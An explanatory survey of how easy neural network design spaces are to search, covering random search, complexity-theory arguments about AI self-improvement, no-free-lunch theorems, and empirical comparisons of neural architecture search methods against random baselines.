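# How searchable the space of neural network designs has proven empirically

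## What makes a design space easy or hard to search

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model, for example, takes in text, passes it through many layers of arithmetic and outputs a probability for each word that might come next. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how wide they are and which ones feed into which, but not the values of the weights. Training sets those values by running the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the latest answers less wrong.

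The loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. For a language model, the loss on a single word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. A model that gave that word a probability of 1/4 has a loss of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), and a model that gave it a probability of 1 has a loss of zero. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the model's pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is its average loss over a large body of text it has not trained on. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, argues that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces, and he proposes the loss as a common measure for comparing developers. Such a comparison requires scoring every model on the same text. In *Interpreting a recent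 acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed OpenAI figures for 13 models, all scored on the same held-out sample of the company's own code.

Before training starts, people choose an architecture, an optimizer, which is the rule that converts measured errors into changes of the weights, and a learning rate, which sets how big those changes are, among many other things. Practitioners call such settings hyperparameters to distinguish them from the weights, which are learned during training. The training recipe is all of these choices except the architecture: optimizer, learning-rate schedule, order of the data and so on. It can matter more than the architecture. Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, cite a case on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where better training methods,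 longer training and a wider network together added 3% to accuracy, while picking the best of the available architectures added less than 1%. All these choices, along with data handling and the code, make up the design space.

Two training runs of the same design rarely score the same, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. A number called the random seed determines both. The spread of results across seeds is the noise floor, and telling a smaller gain from luck takes many repeated runs. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, *Quasi-random search*, a page of Google's tuning guide, puts the variation at around 0.1 percentage points either way on an error rate of about 23%. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, retrained selected configurations of the smaller ResNet18 128 times each and found a standard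 deviation of about 0.12 points once the settings were reasonable. The noise floor also limits ablations, which are experiments that remove or revert one component of a design to measure what it contributed.

### Thirty switches

Suppose a designer faces 30 on/off choices, such as whether to include a certain kind of layer or whether to warm up the learning rate gradually. That makes 2^30 combinations, a little over a billion.

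Suppose also that exactly one combination works and all the others score equally badly, which makes this a needle-in-a-haystack search. A failed test then rules out one combination and gives no hint about the rest. A method that learns only from scores can do no better than try combinations in random order without repeats. According to the survey *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), this takes (N + 1)/2 tests on average in a space of N designs. For 30 switches, that is about 537 million tests. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) concludes that hill-climbers, evolutionary algorithms and ant-colony methods cannot beat this average.

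The search is far easier if each correct choice raises the score by some amount of its own, however the other 29 switches are set. The designer can then test any starting combination, flip the switches one at a time and keep each flip that helps. This is hill-climbing, a search that makes small changes and keeps only those that improve the result. It needs at most 31 tests here. At an hour per test, that is a little over a day, compared with some 61,000 years for the needle. The number of designs is the same in both cases, so size alone indicates almost nothing about how hard a design space is to search.

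In a case between these extremes, the switches come in six groups of five, and a group adds to the score only when all five of its switches are right. Trying the 32 settings of each group in turn takes at most 187 tests. Putting the same switches in three groups of ten raises the maximum to about 3,000. The number of tests depends much more on how many choices have to be right together than on how many choices there are.

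How easy a design space is to search also depends on whether the score distinguishes designs that are close to a good one from those that are not. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulated organisms with 20 possible connections in a neural net, only one wiring of which gave any advantage. Evolution by itself never found it. Hinton and Nowlan then let the genes leave some connections open, for the organism to set by trial and error during its life. An organism with most of its genes right now had a fair chance of finding the good wiring, so being close became an advantage. Evolution then found the wiring with far fewer organisms than the million or so that blind search would need, even though it was as rare as before. Hinton and Nowlan compare the change to hunting for a needle while someone tells you when you are getting close. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, loss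 can give a designer that kind of signal, because it registers small differences between mediocre designs.

### How common good designs are

"Searchable" covers five properties that can vary separately: how common good designs are, whether similar designs perform similarly, whether improvements combine, whether they transfer to other settings, and how much compute one evaluation takes.

If good designs are common, a designer hardly needs a method. Random search (draw designs at random, evaluate each, keep the best) will do, and its success rate follows from a short calculation. Let q be the fraction of designs that count as good. One draw misses them with probability 1 − q, and n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one draw succeeds is therefore

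1 − (1 − q)^n.

If a fraction p of designs is good enough, n independent random draws will find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) uses this formula for a target that fills 1% of the space. A 95% chance of success takes 59 draws if the target is the top 5% of designs, 299 if it is the top 1%, and about three billion if it is a single design among 2^30. The number of draws depends on the fraction of designs that are good enough, not on the size of the space.

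A random search of 59 designs will very probably find one in the top 5%, but that is only a rank and doesn't guarantee quality. If every design in the space scores between 60% and 62% accuracy, even the best will be bad. Conversely, if experts have already filled the space with good designs, a random pick will do well because of their choices rather than the search method. In a narrow space of seven hyperparameters, Bergstra and Bengio found that 8 random draws matched or beat an earlier search over a regular grid that averaged 100 trials. When they widened the space to include more ways of preparing the data, many of them harmful, good designs became rarer, and it took 32 draws to beat the grid consistently. But the best designs in the wider space were better, and with 64 or more draws it yielded better networks than the narrow one had.

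Comparing two design spaces by their best known networks can mislead, because a larger sample has more chances to include an unusually good network. *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* (2019) demonstrates this with samples of 100 and 1,000 networks from the same space. It then plots the fraction of sampled networks that fall below each error level, and the curves for the two samples look nearly identical. *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020) uses the same kind of curve, with 500 trained networks, to judge whether a change to a design space has improved the space as a whole.

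Lourie and colleagues derive how quickly good designs become rarer near the best score when the settings are numerical. Near the best point, the loss surface looks like a smooth bowl, and the fraction of designs within a given distance of the best score shrinks as that distance to the power d/2, where d is the number of settings that effectively matter. Halving the remaining gap takes about four times as many draws when d = 4, and about a thousand times as many when d = 20. The difficulty of the search therefore depends heavily on d, which has often been small in practice. Bergstra and Bengio estimated that only one to four of their seven hyperparameters mattered on any one data set.

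### Whether neighbours perform alike

Hill-climbing needs a design's score to help predict the scores of neighbouring designs. Researchers describe this relationship using a fitness landscape, which *Revealing Domain-Spatiality Patterns for Configuration Tuning* (2026) defines as a set of designs, a rule for which designs are neighbours, and a score for each design. A local optimum is a design that scores better than all its neighbours but may not be the best overall, and a rugged landscape has many local optima.

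*Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (White, Nolen and Savani, 2020) measured this directly for a small set of architectures. Neural architecture search (NAS) is automated search over a set of designs fixed in advance. Here, each design has six connections, and each connection carries one of five operations, which gives 5^6 = 15,625 designs. The study used an existing benchmark that stores the results of training every design three times, so testing a design takes only a table lookup. White and colleagues started a hill-climber from each of the 15,625 designs. At every step, it checked all designs that differed in one operation, moved to the best, and stopped when none was better than the current design.

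| Scores used | Starts that reached the best design | Local optima |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three training runs | 47.4% | 21 |
| One run's score, with its normal noise | 6.71% | 55 |
| Random numbers in place of scores | 0.717% | 616 |

The bottom row shows how hill-climbing does when the performance of neighbouring designs is unrelated, which is far from true of real architectures. The gap between the top two rows is perhaps more surprising, because the designs are identical. Averaging over just three seeds makes hill-climbing seven times as likely to find the best one, so a good part of the apparent ruggedness is measurement error.

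Smoothness also varies within a design space. On the same menu, *Architecture-Aware Minimization (A$^2$M)* (2025) found that neighbours of high-scoring architectures score almost the same, while the scores around mediocre and poor ones vary more. A larger menu of about 10^18 architectures showed a similar pattern. Lourie and colleagues saw something comparable in hyperparameters. In three settings, with 1,024 training runs each, the smooth bowl accounted for the best 34% to 57% of random draws, but this simple structure broke down among bad configurations. Their language model had only 33 million weights, and they varied between five and eight hyperparameters at a time, so this is much weaker evidence about inventing a new design than about tuning a known one.

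A search that stops at a local optimum can still find an accurate architecture. *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (2023) reports that hill climbing from a random architecture had a 50% chance of ending above 94.3% accuracy, after about three steps on average.

### Whether gains combine and transfer, and what a test costs

The other properties concern what happens after someone finds an improvement, and measuring them requires a common unit, because a drop in loss of 0.02 means little by itself. The usual unit is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement reduces the computation needed to reach the same performance. For example, an innovation that halves the computation needed for a given loss has a gain of 2 (*Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023)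 estimates the gain by looking for cases where a smaller model with an enhancement outperforms a larger one without it.

Testing improvements one by one doesn't show how much they will help together. Suppose the old design needs 1,000 hours on some machine to reach a loss of 3.0. A new optimizer cuts this to 500 hours, a gain of 2x, and a new kind of layer, tested separately, cuts it to 667 hours, a gain of 1.5x. If the two combine fully, the gains multiply to 3x and the job takes 333 hours. If both fix the same weakness, using them together may still take 500 hours. Thirty separately verified improvements could therefore amount to an enormous advance or to hardly more than the best single one.

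Transfer means that a gain found in one codebase, task or model size appears again in another. It can fail even between similar problems. Bergstra and Bengio found that the learning rate mattered on all their data sets, but which other settings mattered varied between data sets. Transfer across scales is harder still. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C) of the training computation C, where the new method with computation C/f(C) matches the old method with C. An improvement is scale-dependent if f changes with C. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes advances that help little, or even hurt, with a modest amount of computation but help a lot with a large amount, so a search that tests only small models would discard them.

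Most searches nevertheless have to use small models because of the last property, the compute needed to evaluate a design. Lourie and colleagues note that extensive hyperparameter search is impossible at the scale of modern models, so researchers look for recipes that work across model sizes. Noise further increases the compute needed. To separate two designs by two standard errors when their true difference is half the seed-to-seed standard deviation, an experimenter needs about 32 runs of each, which is easy for a model that trains in minutes but infeasible for one that takes months.

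The evidence therefore needs to show how common good designs are in the spaces that AI researchers actually search, how well small steps lead to them, and how much of what a search finds with little compute still helps when researchers combine it with other gains and scale it up. It comes from theory (much of it about worst cases), controlled comparisons of search methods, re-tests and combinations of published improvements, and the historical record of efficiency gains. More recent evidence comes from machine search in domains where a computer can check each answer exactly, from AI agents that edit training code, and from the leading laboratories' own measurements, which bear most directly on whether better AI will speed up AI research.

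## What theory says about the difficulty of designing networks

Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Several writers have used it to argue that AI systems will not be able to keep improving AI. Reduced to its premises, the argument is:

1. Finding the best design for a neural network is computationally intractable: the work grows so fast that no computer can handle more than small cases.
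2. Building better AI requires finding such designs.
3. Therefore, AI systems that try to improve AI will soon stall.

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) presents a general argument that even computers whose speed grows exponentially cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) concludes that the barriers to self-improvement through better algorithms are too high for an intelligence explosion (a runaway cycle in which each AI builds a smarter one), though it concedes that its case is not decisive.

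In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist Naam calculates how AI self-improvement could stall. He supposes that designing intelligence resembles simulating molecules, where even the fastest approximate methods need four times the work for a problem twice the size. On that assumption, an AI twice as intelligent as its builders could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage only a further 19%, and no later AI would ever be more than twice as intelligent as the first. Complexity theorists count work that grows with the square of a problem's size as tractable, so this is an argument from diminishing returns, not intractability. The square comes from an analogy with chemistry rather than a measurement. Naam also holds the available computing power fixed, an assumption Gwern objects to in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

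### Why training three nodes is hard

The mathematical results behind the first premise are solid. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A quick method for solving one NP-complete problem would therefore make it possible to solve all of them quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

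Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, consider a network with n inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and outputs +1 if the sum passes a threshold and −1 otherwise. The problem is to decide, given a list of examples with the correct answers, whether any weights and thresholds get every example right.

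The proof translates another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into this one. Set splitting is the problem of deciding whether some items can be divided into two groups so that no subset on a given list ends up entirely in one group. Blum and Rivest give the network one input per item. Each single item becomes a negative example and each listed subset becomes a positive one. The all-zero input is also a positive example. With three items and the listed subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the negative examples are 100, 010 and 001, and the positive examples are 110, 011 and 000.

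Each hidden node draws one flat boundary through the space of inputs. If the output node answers +1 only for points on the positive side of both boundaries, every negative example must lie beyond at least one boundary, which sorts the items into two groups. A single boundary that cut off both 100 and 010 would also cut off 110, because a node adds up its weighted inputs. But 110 is a positive example, so items 1 and 2 can't be in the same group. Working weights therefore yield a valid split, and vice versa. Here item 2 goes in one group and items 1 and 3 in the other, and the boundaries 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ = −½ and −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ = −½ classify all six examples correctly. Blum and Rivest add six more examples, on three extra inputs, to rule out other ways of using the output node. A training method that was always fast and correct would therefore solve set splitting, and every other problem in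 NP, quickly.

This theorem concerns the weights of a fixed network. Lee (2026), in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proves a similar result about design. Finding the smallest two-hidden-layer ReLU network that approximates a target function within a given tolerance is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the target function, so that deciding whether the smallest network has zero hidden neurons or at least d + 2, where d is the number of inputs, would solve the puzzle. Neural architecture search belongs to a wider class of nested problems, in which an outer search picks the architecture and an inner one trains its weights. Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, describe that class as strongly NP-hard in general, but also call architecture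 search remarkably successful.

### Why training works anyway

Engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights by following the gradient, with no guarantee of finding the best weights. One explanation for the gap between theorem and practice is that NP-completeness concerns worst cases. If no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, every fast training method fails on some data sets, but those data sets may not resemble photographs or text.

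*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) disputes a paper by van Rooij and colleagues, who claimed to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. Their proof covers any data that a computer can generate quickly, including the output of cryptographic functions designed to be unpredictable. Since it uses no fact about human behaviour, it would also show that networks can't learn to classify ImageNet photographs, which they can. Guerzhoy allows that human behaviour could still be intractable to learn, but a proof would have to use some property of that behaviour.

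It also helps that an engineer needs good weights rather than the best ones. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is NP-hard, yet Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the optimum by 2007. But accepting an approximate solution doesn't always make a problem easy. Blum and Rivest cite work by Judd, who found that training some networks remains NP-complete even if the network only has to get two-thirds of the examples right. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* concedes that much of AI uses rules of thumb to solve problems that are intractable in the worst case, but adds that these rules have limits.

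Another common explanation is overparameterization, or giving a network far more weights than it needs to represent the answer. Blum and Rivest give an early example of why this might help. In one variant of their network, which is also NP-complete to train, the output node indicates whether the two hidden nodes have different values. A single node can classify any data this variant can if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs, and a standard technique finds its weights quickly. With 100 original inputs, the easier network has about 5,000 inputs. A larger network isn't necessarily easy to train, since Blum and Rivest also prove NP-completeness for a family of networks with as many as n² hidden nodes. But their theorems are about the worst-case data for a fixed network, and a designer can choose a network for the data at hand.

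None of these explanations proves that gradient training has to work on real data. That it does is an empirical finding.

### No free lunch

A separate body of theory concerns what a search can learn from the scores it has seen, regardless of computing time. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, take a finite set X of designs, a finite set Y of possible scores and a function f that gives each design a score. A search method tests one design at a time, never repeats one, and can base each choice on everything it has seen. Let P(d | f, m, a) be the probability that method a sees the sequence of scores d in its first m tests on f. Then for any two methods a and b,

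Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over all |Y|^|X| possible functions f. Every method therefore has the same average performance, on any measure that depends only on the scores seen. This holds for hill-climbing, random search and even a method that deliberately moves downhill. Their second theorem covers scoring functions that change between tests. From any given starting function, all methods tie after the first test, averaged over all the one-to-one rules by which the function could change.

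To see why, suppose three designs, A, B and C, stand in a row in that order, and each either works (1) or doesn't (0). Two methods, the climber and the contrarian, get two tests each and start with A. If A works, the climber tests B next; otherwise it tests C. The contrarian does the reverse. The table shows how many working designs each method finds.

| A, B, C | Climber | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
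| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

No cleverer rule could do better, because an untested design works in exactly half of the functions that remain possible, whatever earlier tests showed.

The tie depends on giving all eight functions equal weight, including the two in which B differs from both A and C. If those two never occur, the climber wins by seven to five. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for equally likely functions: all methods tie if and only if every way of shuffling the scores among the designs produces a function in the set. For three designs that either work or don't, only 15 of the 255 possible sets of functions qualify, and the proportion shrinks rapidly as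 designs are added. Any guarantee that neighbours never differ by the maximum amount breaks the condition. For settings that are real numbers, such as the learning rate, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that such theorems hold only in a few extreme cases.

Real design spaces have this kind of structure, which is why hill-climbing in White and colleagues' experiment did much better with real scores than with random numbers. But structure only guarantees that some methods beat others, which Igel and Toussaint call a free appetizer rather than a free lunch. A designer can't tell from this guarantee which method to use or how much it will help.

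The theorems also do not imply that search is hard. If n of N designs are good and nothing indicates where they are, Igel and Toussaint give the average number of tests needed to find a good one as (N + 1)/(n + 1). With 30 on/off switches and a million good combinations, every search method needs about 1,074 tests on average.

### Few settings matter

Bergstra and Bengio attribute the success of random search to low effective dimension. A function of two settings has low effective dimension if one of them nearly determines the score, so that f(x₁, x₂) ≈ g(x₁). In their example with nine trials, a three-by-three grid tries only three values of the setting that matters, each three times, while nine random draws try nine different values.

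The number of random draws needed to find a good design grows quickly with the number of settings that matter. Suppose a design is good if every setting that matters falls in the best tenth of its range. If seven settings matter, a 95% chance of finding a good design takes about 30 million random draws. If only two matter, it takes 299, regardless of how many other settings there are or whether the designer knows which two matter.

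To check this on real networks, Bergstra and Bengio fitted a statistical model to the results of their random trials and estimated how strongly accuracy responded to each of seven settings. Two random draws were often enough for a reasonably good result on data sets where only one or two settings mattered, but it consistently took at least eight where three or four mattered. They also tried random search on 32 settings for deep belief networks, an older type of multilayer network. It matched an expert's combination of manual and grid search on four of seven data sets and beat it on one.

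A space with many settings can be easy to search, which the worst-case results would not suggest. But people had already chosen the settings and sensible ranges for them, and adjusting those settings cannot produce a new kind of layer. Low effective dimension also limits what tuning can achieve, since most settings barely affect the result.

### The cost of the next improvement

A new design only has to beat the current one, so the weakest part of the intractability objection is the claim that better AI requires optimal designs. Gwern notes that chess and Go are computationally hard in the relevant sense, yet machines overtook the best human players. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) accepts that recursive self-improvement is probably NP-complete, but judges that current systems are far enough from the theoretical limits to leave plenty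 of room for improvement.

Rice's theorem implies that no general algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program makes it better. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by judging changes only on behaviour within a limited period, which a computer can always check. Researchers do much the same when they train a modified network for a fixed number of steps and compare losses, though a change that looks good in a short test may fail in a longer one. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), concludes from theory that open-ended self-improvement needs either continued outside input, such as data or computing power, or some ingredient that current systems lack. A search that trains every candidate on real text receives such input.

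A simple model by Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, shows what the cost of the next improvement does depend on. Let r be the fraction of candidate changes that would help. With probability β the searcher's judgement picks out a helpful change, and otherwise the searcher chooses at random. The chance that a given test succeeds is then

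β + (1 − β)r.

If one change in five would help, a searcher with no judgement (β = 0) needs five tests on average, and one with β = 0.1 needs about 3.6. If only one in a hundred would help, the first searcher needs 100 tests and the second about nine. The formula doesn't include the difficulty of finding the best possible design. But the model assumes that a helpful change is always available and that judgement works as well on rare improvements as on common ones, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

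Complexity theory doesn't give values for r and β or show how they change as designs improve. If researchers find the easy improvements first, r will fall and each further gain may take more effort, roughly as Naam expects. A long run of easy improvements wouldn't rule that out. Wolpert and Macready point out that a search method's record on a problem is not enough, by itself, to predict how it will do on the rest of that problem. Such a prediction also needs an assumption about the structure of the design space, and that assumption has to come from measurements on real networks.

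## Random search against neural architecture search

Neural architecture search allows unusually clean measurements of searchability, because researchers can run several search methods on the same set of designs and train every winner in the same way. Random search is the natural baseline. A method may fail to beat it by much either because good designs are rare and the other designs give no clue to where they are, or because the space is full of good designs. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how much better the best designs are than the average one.

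### How architecture search works

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides the task into a search space that defines the allowed architectures, a search strategy that picks the next one to test, and a method for estimating how well it performs. Most of the methods described here date from 2017 to 2020 and are now outdated, but the most careful comparisons with random search come from the same years.

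The networks were mostly image classifiers. They rely on convolutions, which slide a small filter across the image, and pooling, which replaces each small patch with its average or maximum. A whole network involves too many choices to search directly, so the usual search space covers only a small building block, called a cell. Stacking copies of the cell, each with its own weights, gives the full network. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, built each cell from five blocks. For every block, their system, NASNet, makes five choices:

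1. Pick an input: the output of either of the two preceding cells, or of an earlier block in the same cell.
2. Pick a second input from the same options.
3. Pick one of 13 operations to apply to the first input.
4. Pick one of the 13 to apply to the second.
5. Combine the two results, either by adding them or by placing them side by side.

There are about 2 × 10^18 ways to make these choices for one cell, though some produce the same cell. NASNet searches for two cells at once, one that keeps the size of the image and one that halves its height and width. People decide everything else, including how many cells to stack and how wide to make them.

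NASNet searches using reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. A second network, the controller, assigns a probability to every option at every step. The system draws an architecture from these probabilities, trains it and measures its accuracy on images held back from training. It then adjusts the controller to make the choices behind accurate networks more likely. An earlier version of this method used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for 28 days, while NASNet used 500 for four days.

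Evolutionary search is closer to hill-climbing. It keeps a population of architectures, copies the good ones with small random changes, tests the copies and removes other members to make room. *Neural Architecture Search using Progressive Evolution* (Sinha and Chen, 2022) cites one such search that took 3,150 GPU-days, equivalent to one GPU running for 3,150 days.

DARTS, a gradient method, avoids testing architectures one by one. Where other methods pick a single operation for a connection, DARTS applies all of them and adds up the results:

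output = Σ wₒ · o(x), with wₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(αₒ′).

Here x is the input, o runs over the operations and each α is an adjustable number. If three operations have α values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares of the output are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A small change in α changes the loss only slightly, so gradient training can adjust the α values along with the network's weights. At the end, DARTS keeps only the operation with the largest α on each connection. When Cazasnoves, Ganaye and colleagues (2021) tried this approach on satellite images in *Neural Architecture Search in operational context*, it sometimes produced cells that could learn very little because none of their operations had trainable weights.

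The remaining part, evaluation, uses most of the compute. The first methods trained each architecture fully. Early stopping uses less compute by training many architectures briefly and continuing only with the promising ones. Weight sharing uses even less. It trains one large network that contains every architecture in the search space, updating the part that belongs to one architecture at each step. It then scores an architecture by running that architecture's part of the network with the shared weights, without further training. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) reports that on CIFAR-10, full training takes about four GPU-hours per architecture, early stopping 19 minutes on average and weight sharing less than one minute. A method called ENAS introduced weight sharing and reduced the compute for a search from thousands of GPU-days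 to about one. Weight sharing is only worthwhile if architectures that do well with shared weights also do well when trained alone.

### Random search with a fair budget

The original evaluations of ENAS and DARTS compared them with very weak versions of random search. The ENAS evaluation used a single random architecture, and the DARTS evaluation used eight on text and 24 on images. Eight random draws have only about one chance in three of including a design from the top 5%.

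Li and Talwalkar gave random search roughly the same amount of computation as DARTS and stopped training the weaker architectures early. The search trains each randomly drawn architecture for one epoch, or one pass through the training data. The best quarter then get four times as much training, the best quarter of those get four times as much again, and so on up to 300 epochs. The search covered more than 300 architectures on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, and more than 700 on CIFAR-10 within its computation budget. Li and Talwalkar also built a random search with weight sharing, which trains the shared weights on randomly chosen architectures, uses those weights to score thousands of others, and retrains the most promising from scratch.

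Penn Treebank results are in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per word. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error, average | CIFAR-10 error, best seed or run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search as tested for DARTS | 59.4 | 3.29% | – |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% | 2.85% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% | 2.71% |
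| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | – | 2.89% |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% | – |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% | 2.62% |

Random search with early stopping performed about as well as ENAS, with a perplexity of 56.4 against 56.3 on text and an error of 2.85% against 2.89% on images. The image result somewhat overstates random search's performance, since 2.85% was the best of ten training seeds and the average was 3.03%. The text result may overstate ENAS's performance, since Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce 56.3 by training the published architecture with the published code, and got 58.6 when they trained it with the DARTS code. ENAS's developers later released new code with reproduced results, which Li and Talwalkar did not check.

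DARTS beat random search with early stopping on both tasks. But random search with weight sharing came close to DARTS on images and beat it on text, with the best perplexity any architecture search had reached on that benchmark. This suggests that DARTS's lead came mainly from evaluating architectures with little compute, since random choices did about as well as gradients when both methods could do this. The difference between the two is also no larger than the variation between runs of the same search. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their weight-sharing search on text with new seeds, perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5, and six searches on CIFAR-10 gave average errors between 2.85% and 3.00%.

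None of these searches set the overall record. On Penn Treebank, a hand-designed network had already reached a perplexity of 54.4. On CIFAR-10, NASNet and an evolutionary search had found networks with errors of 2.65% and 2.55%, but they used at least 2,000 GPU-days and searched different spaces, so it is unknown how much of their advantage came from the search method.

Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers that introduced new NAS methods at three leading conferences since 2018. Exact reproduction requires the search code, the code for the final training, a record of any extra tuning and the random seeds. Six of the papers came with search code and seven with code for the final training, but none came with seeds, so none was exactly reproducible. Reproducibility matters because rankings are unstable. In four repeats of DARTS, the architecture that was best after 100 training epochs was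 the worst after 600.

### Why so many methods tied

A stricter test compares a search method with random sampling, which draws one design and returns it untested. Lindauer and Hutter distinguish this from random search. Its average score is the mean for the whole space, so any working search method should beat it easily.

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, ran each search method ten times, drew ten random architectures from the same space, and trained all the networks in the same way. On Penn Treebank, the randomly sampled networks had an average perplexity of 60.1 on validation text. ENAS did about the same (59.9), while DARTS (60.6) and NAO (62.0), a method that learns to predict performance, did slightly worse. On CIFAR-10, ENAS and NAO beat random sampling by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, a small gain but larger than chance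 would explain.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, likewise compared eight search methods with random architectures on five image datasets. The methods beat the average random architecture in 27 of the 40 cases, but by more than 1% in only seven. In the worst case, a method did 3.4% worse than the random average.

One reason is that the architectures being searched differed little in accuracy. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS search space on CIFAR-10. The worst scored 96.18%, the best 97.56% and the average 97.03%, so the best beat the average by only about half a point. Part of this small spread was noise. When they trained 32 architectures twice with different seeds, the accuracy of each changed by 0.13 points on average. If the noise is roughly bell-shaped, it accounts for about a quarter of the variance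 among the 214 scores. The two training runs ranked about 74% of pairs of architectures in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Another reason is that the methods picked designs almost at random. Yu and colleagues shrank the search space for text networks to 32 designs and trained each one ten times, using about 5,000 GPU-hours. The designs did differ in quality, with a best perplexity of 65.4 and an average of 69.7. Yet none of the three search methods they tested found the best design in ten attempts, and DARTS did worse than the average design overall. This was largely because of weight sharing. On average, the designs' ranking with shared weights had no correlation with their true ranking. In a larger space of image networks, shared weights put about 60% of pairs in the right order. Sinha and Chen found a similarly weak correlation in another space, equivalent to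 ordering 58% of pairs correctly.

Yu and colleagues then gave ENAS and NAO the true accuracies in place of the shared-weight scores. The average accuracy of the networks they found rose from 91.8% to 93.5% for ENAS and from 92.6% to 93.1% for NAO. The chance of beating random draws rose from 0.07 to 0.90 for ENAS and from 0.62 to 0.92 for NAO. This last comparison favors NAS, because random search got ten draws while each run of NAO could use the accuracies of many designs. The number of draws can be inferred from NAO's best design, which ranked 3,543rd out of 423,624. The chance that ten random draws all rank lower is (1 − 3,543/423,624)^10, or 0.92. The improvement over weight sharing is still informative, because only the quality of the scores changed.

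These ties with random search are poor evidence that good architectures are rare and hard to find. Almost any architecture drawn at random from the DARTS space was good, and in the smaller spaces the search methods failed largely because the scores guiding them were unreliable.

### What complete maps of a space show

The space of 423,624 designs is NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark whose creators trained every design three times on CIFAR-10 and published the results. Each cell has up to five internal nodes, each a small convolution, a larger convolution or a pooling operation. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* that training all these networks would take about 25 years on one of Google's specialised processors. Anyone can use the published results to simulate a search and see how far it ended from the best design.

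Yu and colleagues report that the average design in NAS-Bench-101 has an accuracy of 90.93%, with a standard deviation of 5.84 points. The best has 94.32%, only 3.4 points above the average, so most of the variation comes from bad designs. Wen and colleagues note that many of the networks train unstably or perform very poorly, such as those that contain only pooling. The space therefore has many designs with similar, decent accuracy and a long tail of failures. This makes it less favourable than the space DARTS searches, but decent designs are still easy to find.

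Wen and colleagues compared search methods on this map. They gave each method the accuracy from only one training run per design, as in practice, and judged the design it selected by its average test accuracy over three runs.

| Method | Designs trained | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2,000 | 93.66% |
| Evolution | 2,000 | 93.97% |
| Evolution | 5,000 | 94.04% |
| Train every design and keep the one with the best validation score | 423,624 | 94.18% |

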